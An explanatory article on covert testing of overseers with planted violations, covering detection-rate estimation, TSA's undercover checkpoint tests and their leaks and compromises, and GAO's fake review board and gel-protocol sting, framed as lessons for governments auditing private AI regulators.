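# Covert Testing of Oversight Bodies with Planted Violations

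## How planted violations measure an overseer

Covert testing with planted violations checks whether the people who enforce a rule catch those who break it. A tester deliberately creates a violation, such as a dummy bomb in a suitcase or a false statement in a licence application, presents it to an inspector as an ordinary case, and records whether the inspector notices. Because the tester already knows about the violation, they can identify a miss that might never be discovered in a real case. Governments and researchers have used the method on airport screeners, research ethics boards, product certifiers, licensing offices and laboratories. Here, an *overseer* is any person or body whose job is to catch violations, and a *planted violation* is the fault that the tester creates.

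Planted violations could also help governments that rely on private overseers of artificial intelligence find out how much those overseers miss. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) proposed that governments license competing private regulators, require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them, and suspend or revoke the licences of regulators that fail government tests. Some US states have since passed laws on a related kind of body, the independent verification organisation (IVO). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an IVO as a licensed outside group of experts that judges whether an AI system meets set criteria.

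### Why a count of violations is ambiguous

Suppose an inspector visits 1,000 factories in a year and reports 20 violations. The factories may have committed 20 violations and the inspector found them all, or they may have committed 100 and the inspector found one in five. A minister who reads the report cannot tell whether the industry is well behaved or the inspector is careless. If N is the number of real violations and d is the share that the inspector catches, the number of findings is F = d × N. The minister knows F but not d or N.

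Trends in findings are ambiguous for the same reason. If findings drop by half, the number of violations (N) may have halved, or the detection rate (d) may have. Findings can even rise while the industry's behaviour improves, if inspectors get better at detecting violations.

State inspectors visit American nursing homes on behalf of a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). The share of homes they cited for serious problems fell from about 29% in 1999 to about 16% by January 2005. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Nursing Homes* (2005) that this decline masked serious problems that inspectors were understating. Inspectors were also inconsistent, finding serious deficiencies in about 6% of homes in one state and about 54% in another. Differences in quality could conceivably explain that gap, but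 GAO had earlier found that inspectors were confused about what counted as "actual harm" to a resident.

The ambiguity remained ten years later. GAO's *Nursing Home Quality* reports that between 2005 and 2014, serious deficiencies per home fell by 41% while consumer complaints per home rose by 21%. These figures conflict on whether homes got better or worse, and problems with the data made it hard to tell which was right.

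### Inspecting the same place twice

One way to look for violations that an inspector missed is to send a second inspector. CMS has federal staff re-inspect nursing homes that state teams have recently visited. In 22% of these repeat visits from June 2000 to February 2002, and 28% from March 2002 to December 2004, federal staff found serious deficiencies that the state team had not reported. Some of these may have developed after the state visit, so federal inspectors in five large states also judged which problems must already have existed when the state team came. GAO reported that, by this stricter test, state teams had missed serious deficiencies in 8% to 33% of the repeat visits, depending on the state.

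Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, applied the same idea to private auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there must hire and pay an auditor to measure their pollution. The researchers sent independent technical teams, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, to take the same readings at the same spots. Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

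Checking an inspector with a repeat visit assumes that the second inspector is better than the first. That is a fair assumption for a pollution reading, which any honest person with the right instrument can take, but a much weaker one for a violation that someone has worked to hide. If both inspectors overlook the violation, their reports agree and the miss goes undetected.

Statistical models can also estimate how many violations inspectors miss. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) used data from more than 1,000 federal inspections of reactors to model how often violations occurred, allowing for undetected violations and for detection rates that differed between inspectors. This method needs only ordinary inspection records, but its estimate of what inspectors missed depends on assumptions about how violations arise, and nobody can check that estimate against a known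 number of violations.

A tester who plants a violation knows what the overseer should find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical argument by Rahman (2012) for a similar contract, in which the employer randomly changes some condition and checks whether the monitor reports the change. They thought repeat visits were a good substitute in Gujarat, because pollution already varies somewhat at random. No tester could decently fake some violations, such as an untreated pressure sore in a nursing home.

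### Planting a known number

In the example of the two factory inspectors with 20 findings each, a tester slips 50 planted violations into each one's rounds. The careful inspector finds all 50 and the careless one finds about 10. These shares, 100% and 20%, are their *detection rates*. The tester sets the planted cases aside and divides each inspector's 20 real findings by the detection rate to estimate 20 real violations in the careful inspector's industry and 100 in the careless one's. The planted cases measure the detection rate d, which the tester needs to estimate the number of real violations, N = F ÷ d, from the number of real findings F.

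Software engineers call this calculation fault seeding. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a set of Simon Fraser University course notes, gives the example of a program with 100 deliberate faults. Testing finds 73 of them, along with 219 genuine faults. If testing also found 73% of the genuine faults, the program began with 219 ÷ 0.73 = 300 of them, and 81 remain.

This estimate assumes that genuine faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If they were only half as easy to find, 219 discoveries would imply 600 genuine faults, with 381 still in the program. Crude plants make the overseer look more effective than it is and the remaining problem look smaller, while unusually cunning ones do the reverse. A detection rate therefore applies only to the kind of violation that was planted, and with only a handful of plants, chance alone can change it considerably.

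The rate also depends on what the tester counts as a catch. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers and baggage at US airports, measures the percentage of tests in which screeners both recognise the forbidden item and keep it out of the secure area, so a screener who suspects a bag but lets it through has missed the item.

An overseer can have a high detection rate and still be useless. An inspector who flags every factory, for example, will catch every planted violation. To expose this, the tester adds *clean controls*, which are planted cases with nothing wrong in them, and counts how many the overseer flags. Every planted case then has one of four outcomes: a violation is flagged or missed, or a clean control is flagged or passed.

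| | Overseer flags the case | Overseer passes the case | Rate to calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planted violation** | Detection | Miss | Detection rate = detections ÷ all planted violations |
| **Clean control** | False alarm | Correct pass | False alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all clean controls |

The miss rate is 100% minus the detection rate. The false alarm rate has to be measured separately, and it can greatly change the estimate of real violations. The careless inspector in the earlier example had a 20% detection rate and 20 findings from 1,000 factories. If that inspector also wrongly flags 1% of sound factories, nine or ten of the 20 findings are false alarms, because most factories are sound. The estimate of real violations then falls from 100 to about 53. This correction matters most where nobody checks the findings afterwards. A screener who opens a bag and finds no gun corrects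 the false alarm immediately, but a certifier who rejects a sound product may never learn of the mistake.

### Open tests, stings and standing programmes

Many tests of overseers are *open tests*, in which the overseer knows it is being tested. Airport screeners must pass an annual proficiency review that includes reading X-ray images away from the working checkpoint and demonstrating a pat-down in an unused lane. A screener who fails the same part twice, or in some cases three times, can lose the job, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016). GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008) describes another open test, in which federal staff accompany a state team around a nursing home, where the team can see them.

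An open test measures what overseers can do when they try. In a *covert test* the overseer does not know that the case is planted, so the result reflects how the overseer works on an ordinary day, with its boredom, time pressure and conflicts of interest. The difference was large in Gujarat, where the state already required audit teams to hold relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years. An open examination might well have found little wrong with them. But industrial plants could often buy an audit for less than it cost to take the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them, probably not for lack of skill. For AI, Kalkar and colleagues similarly recommend proficiency tests for evaluators and suggest hiding some of them in routine work, where feasible, to see whether the skill carries over.

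Covert tests can be one-off or repeated. In a *sting*, an investigator sends in a few fakes once and publishes the results. The overseer doesn't expect it, and if even one fake gets through, that proves a violation of that kind can. But a sting gives a government little evidence of whether the overseer is improving. A *standing programme* repeats the tests for years. TSA's former local programme ran roughly 6,500 covert tests a year in six-month cycles, with a report on trends at the end of each. Laboratories have a version called the *blind proficiency test*, in which a made-up sample arrives among the real ones, usually as part of a programme that the laboratory has agreed to.

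Overseers in a standing programme know that they will be tested but not when, which may itself make them more careful. Duflo and colleagues' experiment in Gujarat offers some evidence, though it used repeat visits rather than planted violations. At half the factories in the experiment, auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of an unannounced check, and they were 80% less likely to report a false pass. But these auditors also received a fixed fee from a central fund, worked at factories they had not chosen, and earned more for accuracy in the second year. Duflo and colleagues introduced these changes as a package, so their experiment cannot isolate the effect of the checks.

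### What the results are for

Every such test has three parties: the tester, the overseer, and the *overseen*. The tester usually poses as one of the overseen. At an airport, the overseen are passengers, and an undercover tester can pose as one with little more than a ticket and a plausible story. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government would be the tester, the private regulator the overseer, and the AI company the overseen. The tester and the overseer may work for the same organisation, as they do at TSA, which gives the tester a stake in the score.

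TSA has used its covert test results to find weaknesses, train screeners and measure their performance. To find weaknesses, its Inspection office tries to get weapons and simulated explosives past the whole screening system, so a test can reveal a problem with a machine or a written procedure as well as a screener's mistake. For training, the testers go over what happened with the screeners after a test and explain the correct procedure. To measure performance, TSA reported detection rates from its local tests every quarter to the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes all three uses and gives good reasons to think that they interfere with one another.

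Testing to find weaknesses requires different cases from testing to grade screeners. Testers looking for weaknesses want the newest and most dangerous device that intelligence agencies have heard of, and they move on to another once it gets through. Grading screeners requires the same test at every airport, year after year. In its 2016 report, GAO noted that two airports might receive the same number of the harder "red team" tests but entirely different kinds, which made their scores difficult to compare.

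Training compromises the secrecy that the other two depend on, because screeners who have just discussed a test will talk about it. The Inspection office knows of no reliable way to stop the news from spreading, so it tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round. It also throws out results from screeners who have encountered the same planted item before.

Grading does the most damage when the people running the test are responsible for the score. In 2015 a contractor repeated covert tests that local TSA staff had been running at their own airports, and screeners did worse on the contractor's versions. TSA concluded that its earlier results had probably overstated performance, partly because local staff had trouble keeping the tests secret. It then sent teams from headquarters to repeat a sample of the local tests. From fiscal year 2017 to the first half of 2018, these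 teams still recorded lower detection rates at checkpoints than the local testers did, and the gap exceeded TSA's own limit for reliable data. One screener told GAO that colleagues often recognised a test because the testers at that airport always used the same bag. Carelessness would be enough to explain these problems, and none of this shows that anyone cheated. Local managers also had little reason to complain about a test that their staff kept passing.

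TSA has at times denied using covert tests to grade anyone. Its public statement *Report Encourages Process Improvements, Validates Testing Methodology* (2008) described the tests as a search for vulnerabilities and added, "It is not a test of how good our officers are." The statement was a response to GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008), which described the tests as a way both to identify vulnerabilities and to measure the performance of airport security systems. The distinction made little difference to individual screeners, because federal law barred anyone who failed a covert test from returning to the tested task without retraining.

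## Undercover weapons tests at airport checkpoints

US government agents have carried fake weapons into airport checkpoints since the 1970s, and most of the results are secret. Official summaries describe the findings in a sentence or two and give no detection rates. Journalists have published leaked rates, usually with little detail about how the tests worked, and nobody outside government can check them.

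### The early tests

Before 2001, airlines were responsible for screening passengers and usually hired contractors to do it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checked the contractors by sending agents through checkpoints with dangerous objects. Screeners missed 13% of these objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987, according to a GAO report from 2000, *Long-Standing Problems Impair Airport Screeners' Performance*. They did considerably worse when the FAA made a test closer to what a terrorist might try, so a rising miss rate may mean only that the tests have become harder.

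After the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, the FAA also set up a *red team*, a small group of agents who posed as attackers. One of its leaders, Bogdan Dzakovic, became a whistleblower after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and said the team had beaten airport security up to 90% of the time. He also told the 9/11 Commission that FAA managers had discouraged written reports, avoided retesting some of the worst airports and started announcing "undercover" tests in advance. These were one man's allegations, but the US Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases, announced in 2003 that an official investigation had found gross mismanagement of the red team and a danger to the public. In CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient*, another former FAA agent similarly says the attacks should never have happened, because the government knew about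 the vulnerabilities.

Congress created TSA two months after the attacks, and federal employees replaced the contractors at nearly every airport. TSA is now part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose Inspector General (IG) is an internal watchdog that also reports to Congress. The IG has run its own covert tests since TSA's early years and, unlike TSA, has no stake in a high score. After a round of tests in 2005, the IG reported that screeners had not improved since the previous round and might not improve much without better equipment. If that was right, retraining the screeners who failed would have helped little.

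TSA's own test results leaked in 2007. *USA Today* reported from a classified document that screeners had missed about 75% of fake bombs and bomb parts in Los Angeles and 60% at Chicago O'Hare, but only 20% in San Francisco, where they worked for a private company. It is hard to judge private screening from these figures, because the airports may also have differed in equipment and in how often TSA tested them.

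### The 2006 warning to airport staff

In 2006 the IG covertly tested access controls at several airports, meaning the checks that keep unauthorised people out of restricted areas. Some airport security directors realised that undercover testing was under way and told TSA officials. TSA's Office of Security Operations then alerted its field staff through NetHub, a central communications network. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, the message mentioned that the testers carried fake IDs and included a description of one of them. TSA tried to recall the message within 14 minutes, but nobody alerted the IG. (Defense Daily dates the message to April 2008, evidently a slip, since the tests took place in 2006.)

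The DHS Inspector General later reviewed e-mails and interviewed officials, and concluded that TSA officials had compromised the tests by disclosing the testing methods (*Investigation concerning TSA's compromise of covert testing methods*, 2009).

The officials may not have been trying to cheat. A security office should warn its staff about a stranger with false papers who is probing an airport's defences, and a network that spreads such warnings quickly will also spread news of a test. Whatever the motive, an airport that caught a tester after the message went out had proved very little about its usual security. The worst outcome for the IG would have been to keep collecting good results without knowing that the airports had been warned about its testers.

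### The leaked failure rates

On June 1, 2015, ABC News reported leaked results from an unfinished inspector general audit. Undercover testers had carried fake weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 tests, a miss rate of about 96%, though with so few tests that figure could be off by several points by chance. The same day, Secretary of Homeland Security Jeh Johnson reassigned TSA's acting head, Melvin Carraway, to another post in the department. Johnson also ordered new training for screeners and new tests of the equipment.

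The official account is much less specific. John Roth, then the IG, told Congress later in 2015 that his staff had tested eight airports of different sizes, with consistent results. He attributed the failures to technology, TSA's procedures and human error, but did not give a failure rate.

Roth also told a House subcommittee that TSA's internal tests had shown similar results, and that the latest round "was not a surprise to TSA", as Defense Daily reported. He was presumably referring to the harder tests by TSA's Inspection office, because local TSA staff were recording flattering scores at their own airports. If so, TSA had two very different sets of results for the same screeners, and it reported the more flattering set to the White House.

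DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA’s Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) is a one-page public summary of the IG's next round of checkpoint tests. It reports vulnerabilities in screener performance, equipment and procedures, and makes eight recommendations. The details are classified or restricted, but a source again spoke to ABC News, this time suggesting a failure rate of around 80%. Members of Congress called the findings "disturbing", according to International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*.

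If both leaks were accurate, the detection rate rose from about 4% to about 20% in two years. That might be an improvement, but the public doesn't know how many tests the IG ran in 2017 or whether they were as hard as those in 2015. DHS classifies the detection rates from covert tests, and GAO had to remove them from its 2019 audit, so there is no official public rate to compare with the leaks. A 2022 IG report dealt with checked baggage.

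### How TSA chooses and runs its own tests

TSA tests its screeners far more often than the IG does. Everett Kelley (2026), who leads the screeners' union, told Congress in May 2026 that officers "are tested constantly through covert assessments". In some tests, software adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images. In the others, people pose as passengers and hide an item on their body, in a carry-on bag or in checked luggage. GAO's 2019 audit gives the fullest public account of how TSA planned these undercover tests. At that time, two offices ran them in very different ways.

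The Inspection office based its test scenarios on current intelligence about threats to aviation and on TSA's annual risk assessment. It considered only attacks that would kill people if they succeeded. For each scenario it chose airports at random, mostly from the larger ones, so that it could apply the results more widely. One scenario in fiscal year 2016 took 280 tests.

Experts at headquarters built the planted items and hid them the same way every time. Testers had a detailed cover story about their trip and could not return to an airport for a set period, in case staff recognised them. They recorded details such as the brand of X-ray machine and whether the operator stopped the belt to look at the bag. Inspection set its criteria for throwing out results before each round, so that nobody could later discard inconvenient ones. GAO reviewed the first two reports that Inspection produced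 this way and judged the results to be of good quality, although Inspection had not fully documented why it chose its scenarios.

Inspection's officials told GAO they rarely test weaknesses they already understand well. Checkpoints may therefore score low on a newly devised threat but high on ordinary guns, or they may still have an old weakness that nobody tests any more.

Security Operations, the office responsible for the checkpoints, tested whether screeners followed the written procedures. GAO analysed about 12,000 of its tests from fiscal year 2017. When choosing scenarios, the office's managers relied mainly on their own judgement about which procedures screeners were likely to get wrong, along with past results, media reports and requests from TSA's leaders. They did not consult intelligence agencies or TSA's formal risk assessments.

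TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 attack scenarios involving the lanes for pre-approved, low-risk travellers. Only one of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations chose for the following year's tests involved such a lane. Security Operations managers answered that their tests had to cover the whole range of screening procedures, which is a reasonable aim for grading screeners. But a screener could do well on these tests without facing the attacks that most worried TSA's analysts.

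The local tests also varied by airport. Around 80 teams built their own planted items from a standard kit and materials they bought themselves. TSA officials acknowledged that the resulting differences could make an item easier or harder to find. At one airport, the local official in charge of the tests routinely stood at the checkpoint during them, which may have alerted the screeners.

GAO's auditors watched 22 Security Operations tests, some run by local teams and others by headquarters teams. Screeners passed all of the local tests and failed many of the headquarters tests. The sample is small, but it is consistent with the gap between local and headquarters test results in the national checkpoint data.

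For checked baggage, the two sets of results agreed closely enough to meet TSA's standard. One likely reason is that screeners who inspect checked luggage don't normally see the tester or an official nearby. If so, the trouble at the checkpoints came from how the local teams worked there, and better secrecy could fix much of it.

In fiscal year 2018 TSA began to judge airport security directors partly on how closely their local detection rates matched those of the headquarters teams. This gave directors a reason to avoid easy local tests, which would widen the gap and count against them. But the comparison is rough at a single airport. It uses only the first four local tests of a scenario, so one extra miss lowers the local rate by 25 percentage points.

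TSA also had testers assign each failure one of three causes: the screener did not know the procedure, performed it badly, or did not consider it important enough. Several headquarters testers told GAO that they chose one cause by default after ruling out the other two, and a separate DHS evaluation found that testers were unsure what the categories meant. The record of misses was therefore probably more reliable than the explanations for them. The explanations matter because a screener who does not know a rule needs different help from one who ignores it.

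In July 2018 TSA began moving all of these tests to the Inspection office. TSA also accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations, which included making more use of risk information and finding out what was making the local results unreliable.

### From finding to repair

Covert tests make airports safer only if someone acts on the results. In 2015 TSA set up an agency-wide process for fixing weaknesses, partly because the Inspection office had lacked the authority to make other offices help. By September 2018, Inspection had submitted nine weaknesses to the process, and TSA had formally closed one of them. Closing it took two years and happened because the relevant office changed its policy. GAO's summary lists none as resolved, apparently because GAO does not credit the policy change to the new process.

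The other eight weaknesses had been open for between four months and two and a half years. Three had no office in charge of fixing them for four, five and seven months, until TSA assigned them in September 2018. TSA officials blamed the delays on the complexity of some threats and turnover among leaders and staff. The process had no clear deadlines and no way to escalate stalled cases. Only three of the nine weaknesses directly concerned checkpoint or baggage screening, and Inspection helped other offices introduce temporary measures, so checkpoints were less exposed than the count suggests. Still, several serious findings had gone years without a permanent fix.

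Covert testing has also led to at least one change that passengers would recognise. In early 2016 TSA reviewed its own test results together with the IG's and found that X-ray operators had trouble judging certain types of object, a problem that a single national detection rate could not have identified. TSA tried out new procedures at numerous airports, including a rule that passengers take electronics larger than a mobile phone out of their bags. Detection improved in the trial, and TSA had extended the procedures nationwide by September 2018.

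### The report that TSA's leaders could not read

In July 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the rule requiring most passengers to take off their shoes at checkpoints. She said the agency was "fully confident" in its layers of screening, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. An inspector general audit that used undercover testers at checkpoints then raised doubts about whether the screening technology was ready for the change. The Daily Beast reported that, according to the inspector general, Noem's office had known of the issue since August 26.

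CBS News' *A security warning, buried* uses letters and memos by the IG, Joseph Cuffari, to reconstruct what followed. DHS marked a key finding Top Secret, and a memorandum of September 18, 2025 limited who could see it. The department's list named 13 people: three members of Congress, seven DHS employees, two of the IG's own staff and one person in the Executive Office of the President. It did not include TSA's leadership, and adding anyone required Noem's written permission. Cuffari wrote that from September 18 his office could not discuss the substance of the project with TSA, the agency that would have to fix the problem.

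The IG issued the final report on November 1, 2025. DHS had 90 days, until January 30, 2026, to say whether it agreed with the findings and what it would do about them, but it did not respond by the deadline. The IG's office sent letters in December, February and March, and asked the department to relax the restrictions so that its auditors could talk to TSA. DHS did not answer any of the letters.

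Noem had testified under oath that DHS had carried out all the recommendations. On March 4 Cuffari wrote to Ha Nguyen McNeill, TSA's acting head, that his office had received no evidence of this, "written or oral", so the recommendations remained "open and unresolved". DHS might have made some fixes without documenting them for the IG, but it is hard to see how TSA could have carried out all the recommendations when its leaders were not allowed to read the finding behind them.

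A detailed public report on a checkpoint's weaknesses would help an attacker, but DHS has withheld such details from the public before without keeping them from TSA. GAO gave its classified audit to the government in January 2019, worked with DHS on a public version that omitted the detection rates, and published that version in April with TSA's agreement to every recommendation. In 2025 the restrictions kept the finding from the people who ran the checkpoints, and it's not clear what protection this added.

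Markwayne Mullin replaced Noem in late March 2026. The day after he was sworn in, McNeill testified at a House hearing on a government shutdown that had left screeners unpaid. TSA had lost 480 officers since February, and daily absences at checkpoints had risen from 4% to 11%, according to AAAE's *Hearing Report* (2026), a summary by an association of airport executives. Even if TSA had been able to see the detection rates from tests in 2025, they might not have applied to such short-staffed checkpoints.

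Little about the dispute has become public since then. At a House hearing on November 18, 2026, Mullin told Representative Eli Crane that the shoe policy had never put anyone at risk (Stepheny Price, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*). The briefing that worried Crane is classified, so it is unclear whether it concerned the IG's tests. Mullin's assurance doesn't show whether TSA has made the fixes the IG wanted.

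### One layer of several

TSA has long argued that a failed checkpoint test is not the same as a successful attack. The agency told Rahmanan (2026), in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*, that it also relies on intelligence sharing, dog teams, unpredictable security measures and cooperation with the aviation industry. The security technologist Bruce Schneier agrees that much of the protection comes from outside the checkpoint, but he credits reinforced cockpit doors and passengers willing to fight back, and considers much of the checkpoint routine theatre.

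The argument about layers is correct but incomplete, because a better checkpoint would still reduce the danger that the other layers leave. Suppose that other defences stop 90 of every 100 would-be attackers before they reach a checkpoint. If the checkpoint misses 96% of the remaining ten, nine or ten get through. Lowering the miss rate to 50% would cut that number by almost half, to five. The benefit could be smaller, because plotters who escape the intelligence agencies may also be better than average at hiding a weapon.

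The checkpoint's importance also depends on the type of attack. A locked cockpit door may stop a hijacker, but it won't stop a passenger from detonating a bomb in the cabin, so the checkpoint is one of the last chances to prevent that explosion.

Screening may also deter people from attempting an attack, which a covert test cannot measure because the tester always makes the attempt. Jeffrey Price, an aviation professor who defends the screening system, pointed out to Rahmanan that hijackings of US airliners fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, the year universal screening began. Screening was not the only cause, but even the primitive checkpoints of the time may have deterred people. Deterrence depends on what attackers believe about their chances, which is one of the better arguments for keeping detection rates secret.

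Some TSA officials have also objected that the testers know too much. John Pistole, who led TSA from 2010 to 2014, called its red-team testers "super terrorists" because they knew the agency's procedures in detail. Roth, however, told Congress in 2015 that the IG's testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training. His account answers the objection to the testers themselves, but someone with inside knowledge may still have helped design the scenario or the planted item.

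The complaint fits TSA's headquarters teams better, because their testers are screeners and supervisors from airports around the country. But it can't easily explain the gap between the headquarters and local teams' results, since TSA staff who knew the procedures also ran the local tests.

Jeffrey Price also warns against judging today's checkpoints by old government findings, because technology and procedures have changed, and he wants to see more recent tests. His objection is fair when people still quote 67 failures in 70 tests as the current rate. The IG's 2025 audit was a more recent test, but DHS allowed only 13 people to see its key finding.

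## A fake medical device sent to private research ethics boards

Some of the boards that approve medical experiments are private companies paid by the businesses whose experiments they review. In 2008, GAO investigators sent three of these boards a made-up plan to pour an untested gel into women's abdomens after surgery. One board approved it unanimously and, within six months, announced that it was closing.

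### Boards that companies choose and pay

In the United States, researchers generally need the approval of an *institutional review board* (IRB) before they can experiment on people. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) traces the system to a 1974 law that Congress passed after the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. An IRB has at least five members from varied backgrounds, including at least one non-scientist. They read the study's written plan, called the *protocol*, and approve it, reject it or ask for changes. Before approving a study, they must decide that it minimises the risks to participants, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, and that participants will know enough to give informed consent.

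Universities run most IRBs. *Independent* IRBs have no tie to the institutions that conduct or sponsor research, and they review studies for a fee. They are much like the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed for AI, in that a company must get approval from an outside overseer but chooses and pays that overseer. A board that rejects too many studies may lose clients, while the people it is supposed to protect pay it nothing. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* describes this as a conflict between a financial incentive to approve research and a legal duty to protect participants.

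The main difference is that Hadfield and Clark wanted the government to license the private regulators and test their results. In 2008 nobody had to pass a competence test to open an IRB, and some boards did not have to register.

Congress became interested because of Ketek, an antibiotic later linked to liver failure and deaths. A whistleblower reported fraud in a Ketek trial to the IRB overseeing it, but the board let the trial continue without examining the reports, according to Representative Bart Stupak. Stupak chaired the subcommittee that asked GAO to run undercover tests, and he presided over the hearing on the results in March 2009. The transcript is the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012).

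The subcommittee also worried about *IRB shopping*, in which a company takes a rejected study to other boards until one approves it. In 2002 the government considered making researchers disclose earlier rejections. It dropped the idea in 2006 because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, saw little evidence of a problem.

### A fictitious board and a fictitious company

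GAO ran three linked tests between January 2008 and March 2009. The official account is *Human Subjects Research* (2009) by Gregory Kutz, then GAO's head of special investigations.

In the first test, the investigators created a fake IRB with fictitious officials, a mailbox in place of an office and a website that resembled those of real boards. They registered it online with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which added it to a public directory. At the hearing, members of Congress revealed that the board's president was a three-legged dog called Trooper. GAO's false names also included April Phuls, Timothy Wittless and the town of Chetesville, Arizona.

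The investigators then advertised the board's services, promising "Fast Approval!" Five real companies enquired, and a sixth sent a protocol, asking the board to approve one of the company's clinics as a new site for trials involving invasive surgery. A research coordinator later said that the low price and quick turnaround were what appealed. GAO turned the work down and destroyed the documents. The fake board could have approved the new site without registering with any federal agency, because the trials were privately funded and involved no product that the FDA regulates.

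In the second test, GAO invented a medical device company and applied to HHS for an *assurance*, which is a promise to follow the federal rules on human research. An institution must have one before it can receive federal money for such research. The application named the fake IRB as the company's reviewer. Federal rules required HHS to consider whether that board was adequate, but HHS approved the application without speaking to anyone. Three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, and they did not check whether the information was true.

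Jerry Menikoff, who ran the responsible HHS office, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), told the subcommittee that the register of IRBs was more like a phone book than a seal of approval. He also said that GAO had not managed to obtain any federal money, which would have required review by expert panels. GAO had not applied for any; Kutz explained that a fake application might have displaced a real one.

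Menikoff's answer is fair about federal grants, but a listing can mislead other people. GAO put the assurance number on the fake company's website, and staff at one of the real IRBs later said the number had made the company look credible. OHRP has since added disclaimers to its web pages saying that a listing does not mean OHRP has evaluated a board's competence.

### One protocol, three real boards

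For the third test, GAO's investigators wrote a protocol for Adhesiabloc, a gel that would supposedly reduce *adhesions*, the internal scar tissue that can form after surgery. The protocol called for putting a litre of the gel in each woman's abdomen. Propylene glycol, a common chemical, made up 2.5% of the gel, and the protocol did not identify the rest. The surgeon had to leave the room while someone else applied the gel. A second operation about 20 weeks later would show whether it had worked. The protocol mentioned animal studies but gave no results.

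Stupak said GAO had based the protocol on a real study of a product withdrawn after deaths and infections. Kutz said the investigators, who had no medical expertise, had copied only the format of a document on the FDA's website and made up the ingredients. They also forged a CV and a Virginia medical licence for the lead researcher. The licence was dated 1990, though Virginia doctors must renew theirs every two years.

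The investigators sent the protocol to three independent boards. Coast IRB, of Colorado Springs, gave it conditional approval at the end of October 2008 and asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level. A week later, all seven of its members voted in favour. Its minutes describe the gel as "probably very safe".

The other two boards, which Stupak identified as Fox and Argus, reacted very differently to the same protocol. Fox asked for the results of the animal tests, and one of its employees called the protocol "junk" and never passed it on to the board. Argus asked where the operations would take place and who would take the tissue samples. One of its members, who claimed 15 years of experience, called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said the board had voted unanimously against it. GAO withdrew the protocol from both boards because its investigators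 could not answer the boards' questions.

Coast could have discovered most of the problems with little work. GAO had told it that the FDA had cleared the gel for sale, and a search of the FDA's public database would have found no such clearance. Coast's main reviewer, a doctor, wondered whether the claim was true, but nobody followed up, and the doctor told colleagues by e-mail that a lack of clearance would not change the recommendation. Coast never saw the animal studies. It did not ask about the other 97.5% of the gel or check that the company existed. The board's chair relied on the doctor's recommendation and voted without reading the full protocol.

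In February 2009 the subcommittee asked Coast for its documents on the study. Coast's staff then took three or four hours to discover that the company, the licence and the clearance were fake.

GAO planted two faults in the application, an unsafe study and a false identity. Two of the three boards caught the unsafe study, but none questioned the CV or the licence. Fox and Argus might have checked these later if the protocol had been good enough to continue with. Still, a fraudster with a better protocol might have had a good chance of approval from all three.

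### What the design could and could not show

A covert test works only if the tester knows that the planted case is a violation. GAO had not established that the gel was harmful, and Kutz told the subcommittee that he lacked the expertise to judge. The day before the hearing, Coast obtained a report from toxicologists who found no scientific basis for calling the gel's ingredients unsafe at the proposed dose. Stupak replied that no expert could have assessed the other 97.5% of the gel, because GAO had never decided what it was.

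Fox and Argus had the stronger argument in that exchange. The protocol was flawed because it lacked evidence that the gel was safe, and a board could notice that without knowing whether the gel was toxic. The FDA later similarly found that Coast had failed to determine whether the study's risks were minimised and reasonable.

The comparison was not quite fair to Coast, however. Kutz testified that GAO supplied the false FDA clearance to only one of the boards. Coast's minutes show that its members treated this clearance as a reason to skip further risk assessment, so it probably made the protocol easier to approve. Fox and Argus may have seen a more obviously alarming application.

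GAO also chose the three boards because their paperwork requirements seemed light. Coast drew extra attention by sending out a coupon for a free review, worth $1,300, that invited researchers to "coast through your next study". A board picked this way is likely to be more lenient than average, so the result does not mean that a third of all IRBs would have approved the gel. Three boards would be too few to estimate that share even if GAO had picked them at random. Daniel Dueber, Coast's chief executive, asked why GAO had not tested 40 or 50. Kutz told the subcommittee that he could not say whether the results were isolated cases or signs of a wider problem.

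Picking lenient boards made sense for finding a weakness, though, because a company with a dangerous study would do the same. In its first e-mails, GAO told the boards that it was shopping for an IRB. Kutz believed that, as the law stood, a real company could have ignored the two rejections and used Coast's approval. When companies can shop around, the most lenient board matters more than the typical one. If each board independently rejected a bad protocol nine times out of ten, a company that tried ten boards would still have about a 65% chance of getting at least one approval.

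GAO sent the boards a single protocol, with no sound study as a control. A control could have shown whether Fox and Argus were good at spotting dangerous research or were strict with every study. Their questions about infection, sterility and animal data suggest they knew what to look for. GAO's later test of the Energy Star label for efficient appliances used many more planted cases.

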